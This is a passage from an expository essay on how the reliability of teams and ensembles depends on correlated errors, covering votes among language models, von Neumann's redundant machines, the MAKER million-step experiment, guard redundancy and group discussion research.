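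Pivato shows that voters who influence one another through a social network can meet the condition if the network is not too densely connected. He also cites Dietrich and List's 2004 proof that voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources can't become more reliable than those sources, however many voters there are. New members therefore add most when they bring new sources. But separate sources can still share a cause of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who run separate tests for a virus on one patient, whose physiology may make all the tests unreliable.

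### Shared errors among language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their errors are likely to have common causes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the models' errors overlap, using answers from two public leaderboards. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042.

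Researchers looked at the questions that both language models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although they come from different companies and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

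This measure counts only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often they miss the same ones and is not the ρ in the effective-number formula. It is more relevant to whether wrong answers will scatter or combine into a majority.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, the regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the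 pattern has continued, the best models of late 2026 would be poor at correcting one another.

Part of this pattern could come from faulty questions. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a more accurate model's errors.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the models' shared errors explain only part of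 the difference.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether a vote among models could overcome such errors. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with four options each and no web search.

| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Average model | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of 15 models | 0.843 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
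| At least one model right | 0.984 |

The vote beat the average model by almost ten points but fell six points short of the best. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues say the vote didn't match the best model because the models' errors were correlated. Unequal ability also contributed, since weaker models could outvote Gemini, but it can't explain most of the loss. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy would have had a correct majority about 98% of the time.

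At least one of fifteen people guessing independently among four options would be right 98.7% of the time, so the researchers are too generous in taking the 0.984 as a sign that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. They also conclude that no way of combining the answers without an answer key could recover the lost accuracy, but the only combination they report is a simple majority vote. They did not report testing log-odds weights, for example, which would have given Gemini more influence.

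### Varying the prompts and choosing the models

One possible remedy is to make a model approach a problem in different ways. Nitarach (2026, *Model Capability Dominates*) tried this in AIMO 3, a competition for AI systems with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. His system had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each problem eight times, then held a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

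In some attempts, he then told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it. Three mixtures of these prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. Each was a single run, so the differences are well within normal variation. When all eight attempts used the same new prompt, the scores were 37, 39 and 36 for the three prompts, which suggests that any gain in variety came with weaker attempts. Changing the model had a much larger effect, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31 with the same number of attempts.

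Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, because the model's answers were highly random. His calculation can't support this, because he estimated each problem's success rate and correlation from the same votes. His formula then gives −1/(N − 1) for any set of N votes, which is −0.14 for eight votes. The experiment is evidence that varied prompts didn't help much in this system, but it doesn't establish why.

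Another remedy is to choose models whose errors overlap less. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models err independently, the best group of k models is the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may add more information than a more accurate one.

Their model of correlation gives each AI model a hidden score on each true-or-false question:

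√ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ.

U is how easy the question is for all the models, and ξ is the individual model's luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold t, which is set so that Φ(t), the area of the bell curve below t, equals the model's error rate. In a very large group, luck averages out and the majority is wrong whenever the question is hard enough that √ρ U is below t. This happens with probability

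Φ(t/√ρ).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that when models share errors, no rule for combining their votes can push the error rate below a certain minimum. If each model is right 80% of the time, that minimum is about 6% for a ρ of 0.3, 13% for 0.55 and 19% for 0.9. These values of ρ can't go straight into the effective-number formula, because here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores.

A test of the approach used 12 models and 4,183 medical exam questions, turned into true-or-false statements. The models' hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.55, with about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies. The method built a group by repeatedly adding the model that gave the most new information about the right answer. The resulting group of five came from four companies and had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for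 a group of the five most accurate models, most of them from OpenAI. The best single model had an error rate of about 16.9%, so only the carefully selected group improved on it, and only slightly.

A simpler rule that penalised models for giving similar answers did worse, with an error rate of about 17.3%, because it added much weaker models for variety. People could add another kind of variety if their mistakes overlap less with AI models' mistakes than the models' mistakes overlap with one another.

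The limit on votes may not apply to a method that also examines the members' reasoning. On the panel of nine AI judges, established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model find the steps where agents' arguments diverged and judge which branch had better support. This raised accuracy over majority voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of agent team. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may make shared mistakes that are harder to spot.

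## Can a team be made more reliable than every one of its parts?

A chain of fallible steps becomes less reliable as it gets longer, while a vote among competent, independent judges becomes more reliable as more of them join. Redundancy adds voting to a chain by having several members do the same step and taking a vote on the result before the next step begins. How much the team gains depends heavily on the combiner, the part that counts the votes, because it can fail too.

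### Von Neumann's machines

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out what happens when every part of a machine can fail, including the parts that count votes. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, he studied networks of simple switches, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

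Errors accumulate in such a network. Suppose a memory circuit has a 0.5% chance of flipping its stored "yes" or "no" on each cycle. The chance that it holds the right value is 68% after 100 cycles and about 50% after 1,000.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a network on the same input and pass their outputs to a switch that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority switch also errs with probability ε, so the final output is wrong with probability

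ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority switch errs 1% of the time, the final output is wrong 3.7% of the time. If the switch also errs 10% of the time, the output is wrong 12.2% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

When the network repeats this at stage after stage, the error rate settles at about ε + 3ε² for small ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate settles at one half and the output becomes worthless. The limit of 1/6 applies only under the most favourable conditions, and for a construction that works with any network, von Neumann needed ε below 0.73%. The number of switches roughly triples with each extra step in the longest chain, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

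A machine of this kind can never be more reliable than its last switch, which produces the output. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do, and anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, the machine corrects errors in the bundle. In one version, it splits every wire into three, shuffles them all and takes the majority of each new group of three. If 10% of the wires were wrong, this reduces the share to 2.8%, not counting new errors. The shuffling is essential because three wires from the same switch are either all right or all wrong.

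Von Neumann calculated that ε must be below 1.07% for a similar design built from another kind of switch. If each switch errs 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time and a bundle of 10,000 about three times in ten billion. A machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts, at least if they fail independently, which von Neumann acknowledged was unrealistic. But if a single switch has to act on the bundle's output, the machine again can't be more reliable than that switch.

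The design also required so much redundancy that von Neumann considered it impractical with the technology of his day. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed about 14,000 times as many wires to run for eight hours between errors. The redundancy grows slowly with the size of the machine, though. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), his design replaces n perfect components with on the order of n log n fallible ones.

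### Where to put the vote

Engineers often use just three copies and one voter, which is called triple modular redundancy. If the voter never fails and each copy is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

In a chain, it matters a lot where the votes are placed. Take the earlier chain of ten independent steps, each 95% reliable, and suppose that two wrong copies always outvote a right one.

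| Arrangement | If voters never fail | If each voter fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, no votes | 60% | 60% |
| Three whole chains, one vote at the end | 65% | 61% |
| Three copies of each step, a vote after every step | 93% | 56% |

The second and third arrangements use the same thirty copies of steps. With a single vote at the end, one error ruins a whole chain, and two ruined chains make the team fail. With a vote after every step, an error does harm only if another copy of the same step also fails. But voting after every step requires ten voters instead of one, and if the voters are no more reliable than the steps, the team would be better off without them.

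### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses a vote after every step of a much longer chain. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but nearly always failed with more.

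Each agent in MAKER makes only one move. It receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy, and it returns its move and the resulting position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

This avoids the losses that Rong He found when agents summarise one another's work, because each agent passes on the whole position.

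The system then repeats each step with fresh agents until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each agent gives the right answer with probability p and everyone else gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins by a votes to b, with a − b = k, that sequence of votes has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same for every such pair. The right answer therefore wins with probability

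pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The formula is equivalent to the one given earlier for a majority that wins by k votes. The difference is that MAKER keeps asking until the margin is wide enough. For agents that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a flawless million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
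| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Getting a lead of 4 takes about 4.1 votes per step on average. For a task of s steps, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s, much as in von Neumann's design.

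The low cost depends on keeping the steps small. If each agent made 1,000 moves at a time, most of its answers would contain an error, and it would take a very long time to get correct answers that matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also throws out suspect answers before they count as votes. It rejects any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if a program could repair the format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer steps had both of their first two votes wrong, which had happened much more often than it would have if errors were independent.

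For the full run, the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and a lead of 3 votes. If the agents were right 99.9% of the time and made errors independently, the chance of a flawless run would be about 99.9%. MAKER completed every step without an error. One run doesn't show that the true chance was that high, but an agent working without votes would have had practically no chance of a flawless run.

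One step needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues reproduce wrong answers from this step, in which agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two of the agents chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so their votes counted for different answers. The right answer could then win more easily than if all the mistaken agents had agreed.

### What the method needs

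MAKER needs a task that someone has already divided into known steps. For the puzzle, the agents received a strategy that makes every move straightforward. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve it, and present the result as a test of carrying out instructions rather than finding a plan. In a smaller experiment, agents also proposed ways of dividing up multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but multiplication divides into parts much more neatly than a task like planning a research project.

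The answers must also be comparable. Two agents that move the same disk write the same three numbers, so a program can match them. Two good paragraphs of legal advice will almost never match word for word, so a judge would have to decide whether they mean the same thing, and that judge would be a new combiner with its own failure rate.

Finally, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. As in Liu's examples, a high average is not enough. Suppose that at one step in the million, agents are right 40% of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Requiring a lead of 3 then produces the right decision only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 4 lowers this to 16%. The whole task can't succeed more often than this step does, however reliable the other steps are. The researchers suggest rewording the instructions for different agents, which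 might help if the wording causes the shared mistake.

### The combiner as a single point of failure

MAKER's combiner is a short program that compares moves and positions, so it should hardly ever fail. Other combiners may be much less reliable. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include the combiner's failures in their calculation. If the combiner fails with probability v, and at least two of three models fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

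v + (1 − v)Φ.

Better models reduce Φ, but the total can never fall below v, the combiner's own failure rate. In von Neumann's simpler networks, the failure rate of the last switch set the same limit.

Tunctürk and colleagues applied this to a system that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard statements. Three models read the same saved images of each page, and a voter kept every statement that at least two models reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record. They ran each model ten times on nine chemicals, then estimated a range for each failure rate, assuming that 80% of the chemicals people look up have two or more hazard statements.

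| | Failures observed | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, if the voter fails 0.1% of the time | 1 of 90 | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, if the voter fails 5% of the time | – | 8.3–10.8% |
| Vote, if the voter fails 10% of the time | – | 13.1–15.5% |

Voting protected well against the weakest model. In 36 of the 37 cases where one model failed, the vote still produced the right list. But voting did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed. Someone who already knew which model was best would have had little reason to add the other two.

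The 5% failure rate for the voter is hypothetical. It would remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model, and a 10% rate would make the vote worse than Gemini alone.

The estimates for the vote are probably too pessimistic. On pages with several hazard statements, Gemini failed about 10% of the time and Qwen about 43%. If they failed independently, they would both fail on about 4% of these pages, and the calculation assumes that they would then outvote GPT-5-mini. But the vote loses a statement only if two models leave out the same one. Also, if failures were independent, we would expect about three runs in which both Gemini and Qwen failed, but there were none.

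This could easily be luck, because the sample was small. All of Gemini's failures came from one chemical and all of Qwen's from three, so running each model ten times added much less information than testing ten times as many chemicals would have. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted failed chemicals instead of failed runs, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped too much to show which was better. The models may also have remembered some of the hazard statements from their training instead of reading them from the page.

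The vote's one wrong result came from the way the system combined answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer. The backup rule then required the two remaining models to agree, but one of them had left out a statement. The researchers' formula did not cover this rule, so they recommend testing the combining step like any other part, including what it does when a member is missing. They also suggest, but did not test, sending disagreements to a human reviewer, who would have a failure rate too.

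### When extra guards make a site less secure

People can change their behaviour when they know others are doing the same job. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, US officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

His first reason is shared failure, where one fault defeats every copy at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation, and an earlier version of the paper illustrates this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire. The risk of losing the plane is about 1% with one engine and 0.03%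 with two, but it rises to 0.04% with four. An extra guard adds the same kind of risk, because any guard could secretly be working for the attackers.

The second reason is that people may make less effort when others are doing the same job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, yet it crashed, apparently because switches were upside down. Norman suspects that each reviewer was less careful because there were so many others, but the crash alone can't establish this. Agents in MAKER can't shirk in this way because their instructions don't mention other voters.

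Sagan also warns of overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because a system seems safer. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these effects are real but may be too weak to cancel the benefit of extra guards. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the site is safe whenever at least one guard does the job, and the guards succeed or fail independently, the results are as follows:

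| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless. Bunn finds the multiplying models more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero. But he also says that no public data show how effectiveness changes as guards are added. More guards could even make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight.

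Shared failure also has practical remedies. A larger guard force can adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. If one guard in 1,000 were a traitor and pairs formed at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two traitors. A larger force can also survive a traitor more easily. Bunn points out that against three attackers, one traitor among five guards would put the defence in serious trouble, but one among twenty would make little difference.

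Engineers face a similar trade-off with machines. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that a redundant part generally makes a system less likely to fail, but by less than managers tend to assume, because the parts rarely fail independently.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, officials hired more guards whenever security seemed too low. Security rose at first but fell before reaching the target, because the number of supervisors stayed the same and infiltration became easier. Officials responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself. The simulation was built largely on Sagan's assumptions, so it shows that his argument is consistent, not that real sites behave this way. Ghaffarzadegan notes that supervision has to grow along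 with the force.

Bunn proposed settling the question by measuring how forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to stage. These exercises can expose weaknesses in tactics, but they may miss shirking, because guards who know they are being tested have good reason to stay alert.

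## Does discussion bring a group up to its best member?

In a discussion, the members combine their own answers by comparing them and settling on one. The group can do as well as its best member if the members can tell which of them is right. How easily they can tell depends on the kind of question.

### When a correct minority wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished tasks by whether group members can prove an answer to one another. An intellective task has an answer that members can prove with mathematics, logic or other shared rules. A judgmental task calls for an opinion or estimate that nobody can prove during the discussion.

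Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out the conditions under which a member can demonstrate to a group that an answer is correct. The members must accept the same rules and have enough information between them. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the correct solution, and whoever is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. When these conditions hold, a group usually adopts the correct answer even if only one member has found it, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". The task is then disjunctive, meaning that one member's success is enough for the group to succeed, so the group usually does at least as well as its best member.

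The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

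Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that 10% to 20% of people solve this problem alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% got it right. This is slightly better than "truth wins" would predict, because even if one person in five can solve the problem, a random group of five contains a solver only 67% of the time. Some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had at the start, but Moshman and Geil studied only 20 groups, so chance may explain part of the difference.

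### Arguments or confidence?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain these results with their argumentative theory of reasoning, which proposes that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. People are therefore quick to find arguments for their own view and slow to notice the flaws, but they examine other people's arguments more critically. Someone working alone on the Wason task picks the E and the 4, thinks of a reason and stops, but in a group somebody else looks for the mistake. Mercier argues that debate improves reasoning by leading people to spend more of their effort evaluating arguments and less producing them.

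Another possible explanation is that groups follow their most confident member, who is often right. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues tested arguments without any signs of confidence. They gave 42 students short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read another student's argument in print. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for a wrong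 answer switched in none of 35 cases.

A larger online experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people think there is no way to know. Among the 166 people who gave that wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument like the one above. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%). When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only 1 person in 26.

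Trouche and colleagues then let 87 students discuss the puzzle in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% had solved it, and after the discussion 63% had the right answer. All 11 groups that contained a solver adopted the solver's answer. In five of the 11, a single student persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although no member had it beforehand. More than half of the students who ended up with the right answer could then solve two new versions alone, so they had understood the argument rather than just given in. The numbers are small, but confidence alone can't explain these results.

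Groups did not always adopt a correct member's answer. Trouche and colleagues also tested ten-year-olds, who followed the same pattern on two arithmetic problems but not on a third. The third was adapted from a puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. Many people think he made $10, but he made $20. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a solver adopted the right answer, and confident children often prevailed with the wrong one. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, discussion made children's answers to a physics problem worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children had probably not learned. A correct member can demonstrate an answer only to people who have the concepts to follow it, and Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were wrong may have had the more sensible arguments.

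### How pairs combine what they see

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied a task in which neither partner can prove to the other which answer is right. Two people watched two displays of six striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. In one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

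The researchers explained the results with a model in which partners share only their confidence. Let Δ be the difference in contrast, which is positive if the second display contains the odd patch. A person perceives

x = Δ + a random error with standard deviation σ,

and chooses the second display if x is above zero. The person's sensitivity is s = 1/σ, so a less noisy observer is more sensitive. When Δ is positive, the person is right with probability Φ(sΔ), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve up to a given point.

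Confidence in the model is x/σ, the size of the impression compared with that person's usual error. The pair adds the two confidences and follows the sign of the total:

x₁/σ₁ + x₂/σ₂.

The average of this total is (s₁ + s₂)Δ. Dividing by σ gives each person's confidence a variance of 1, so if their errors are independent, the total has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The pair is therefore right with probability Φ((s₁ + s₂)Δ/√2), which means that its sensitivity is

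(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If s₁ is larger, the pair beats its better member when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than s₁, which requires s₂/s₁ to be more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that ratio, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker partner adds as much noise to the total as the stronger one but much less information.

A weaker partner would never do harm if each person could report separately what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is. The pair could then weight each x by its precision, 1/σ², as in the best weighted average. Since precisions add, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is always above s₁. But a person who reports only confidence combines the strength of the impression and its reliability into one number, and the partner can't separate them.

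The following table uses a contrast at which the stronger partner alone is right 84% of the time.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the stronger | Weaker partner alone | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 80% | 85% |

The weakest member limits a pair much less than it limits a conjunctive team. Even if one partner saw nothing, the pair would keep 71% of the stronger partner's sensitivity, so it would do much better than its weaker member but worse than the stronger partner alone.

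In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability were clearly more sensitive than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to some of the images. When only one partner saw the noise, the pairs no longer outperformed their better member on average, and most pairs below the threshold did worse than that member. Pairs that fully shared their evidence would have done better than these pairs did. The researchers concede that the partners may have shared all their evidence and used it badly, although they never heard anyone describe contrast and reliability separately.

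Other pairs could exchange only their choices, not their confidence, and they did no better than their better member even though they learned the right answer after every round. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still beat their better member. The benefit apparently came from discussing each case, not from a record of who was usually right.

Teenagers show a similar pattern. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* reports that pairs of younger adolescents were on average 13% more sensitive than their better member, compared with the 20% the formula predicts from the partners' relative abilities. Pairs of older adolescents were on average 25% more sensitive, compared with a predicted 24%.

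Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, tested whether unequal partners do better if they don't talk. The same person saw the noisier images throughout, so the partners had a good chance to notice who was worse. Pairs who talked still did worse than their better member, while pairs who silently marked their confidence on a five-step scale did about as well as theirs. Among partners who saw equally clear images, however, those who only talked gained the most, and adding the scale to the conversation reduced the gain.

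### When confidence misleads

Sharing confidence helps only if people are more confident when they are right. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested this without discussion, by pairing people's answers afterwards and always taking the more confident one. *Does interaction matter?* explains that this rule can beat both members of a pair. Koriat found that the rule works on questions that most people get right. On questions that most people get wrong, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong, so the rule does worse than the individuals.

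His findings suggest that confidence partly reflects how popular an answer is. In the earlier example, most of the group believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, and many of them would feel sure of it. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), pairs continue to rely on confidence even when it misleads them. Bahrami's formula assumes that confidence is accurate, so it does not apply to such questions.

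*Does interaction matter?* compared discussion with Koriat's rule in a visual task and found that, for partners of very different ability, discussion was much better than following the more confident answer. One partner may be right more often when "fairly sure" than the other is when "certain", and talking lets them correct for some of this difference.

### Equal say for unequal partners

A group could avoid most of the harm from a weak member by giving that member little weight, as log-odds weighting does, but people find this hard. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) compared the weight partners gave each other's opinions in a visual task with the ideal weight. In Denmark, Iran and China, partners treated each other as almost equally competent, whatever their real abilities.

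Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that the study involved 98 men and that each pair made 256 decisions. When partners disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide. The stronger partner was right in about 70% of disagreements but deferred to the other more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner, who was right in only about 30%, deferred about half the time.

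Medical Xpress suggests that the stronger partner should have given way in 30% of disagreements. This is correct only if the stronger partner can tell which 30% the weaker partner has got right. If confidence gave no clue to who was right, the stronger partner should never give way, and the pair would settle 70% of its disagreements correctly. A pair that gave way at random, at the rates seen in the experiment, would settle only about 52% correctly. Real partners could judge each other's confidence, so the bias probably lowered their accuracy by less than this difference of about 18 percentage points.

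The bias persisted when the researchers showed the partners their scores, made the task harder for the weaker partner, or paid for correct decisions. Not knowing who was better therefore can't fully explain the bias. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat others as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. It adds that members of small groups tend to match one another's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

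Answering privately before discussion may also contribute to the bias. Partners did this in most of these experiments, in keeping with Condorcet's assumption of independence. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which partners made no private decision first. Without the private decision, the more reliable partner had more influence and unequal pairs did better. A person with only a faint impression may be more willing to let the other lead than one who has already committed to an answer and feels entitled to defend it.

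### Information that stays hidden

Sometimes no member has the right answer, but the group has enough information to find it. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four good things about Ben. Each also knows two of six good things about Ana, with no overlap. Each person therefore prefers Ben by four points to two. If they combined what they know, they would prefer Ana by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

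In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a candidate for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information to form a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four members know comes up unless all four leave it out, which gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The discussion therefore consists mostly of what everyone already knows, which favours the wrong candidate. The calculation is the same as for a disjunctive task, but here extra members make the group more likely to bring up facts that everyone already knows.

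People also tend to arrive with a preference, which affects how they judge new facts. If a member finally mentions one of Ana's strengths, the others may dismiss it because they all prefer Ben and have heard one another agree.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles, which are problems designed so that the facts every member knows favor the wrong option. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. This figure does not show how often ordinary committees go wrong, because the facts their members share may favor the right option, and then repeating them does little harm.

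### Estimates that converge

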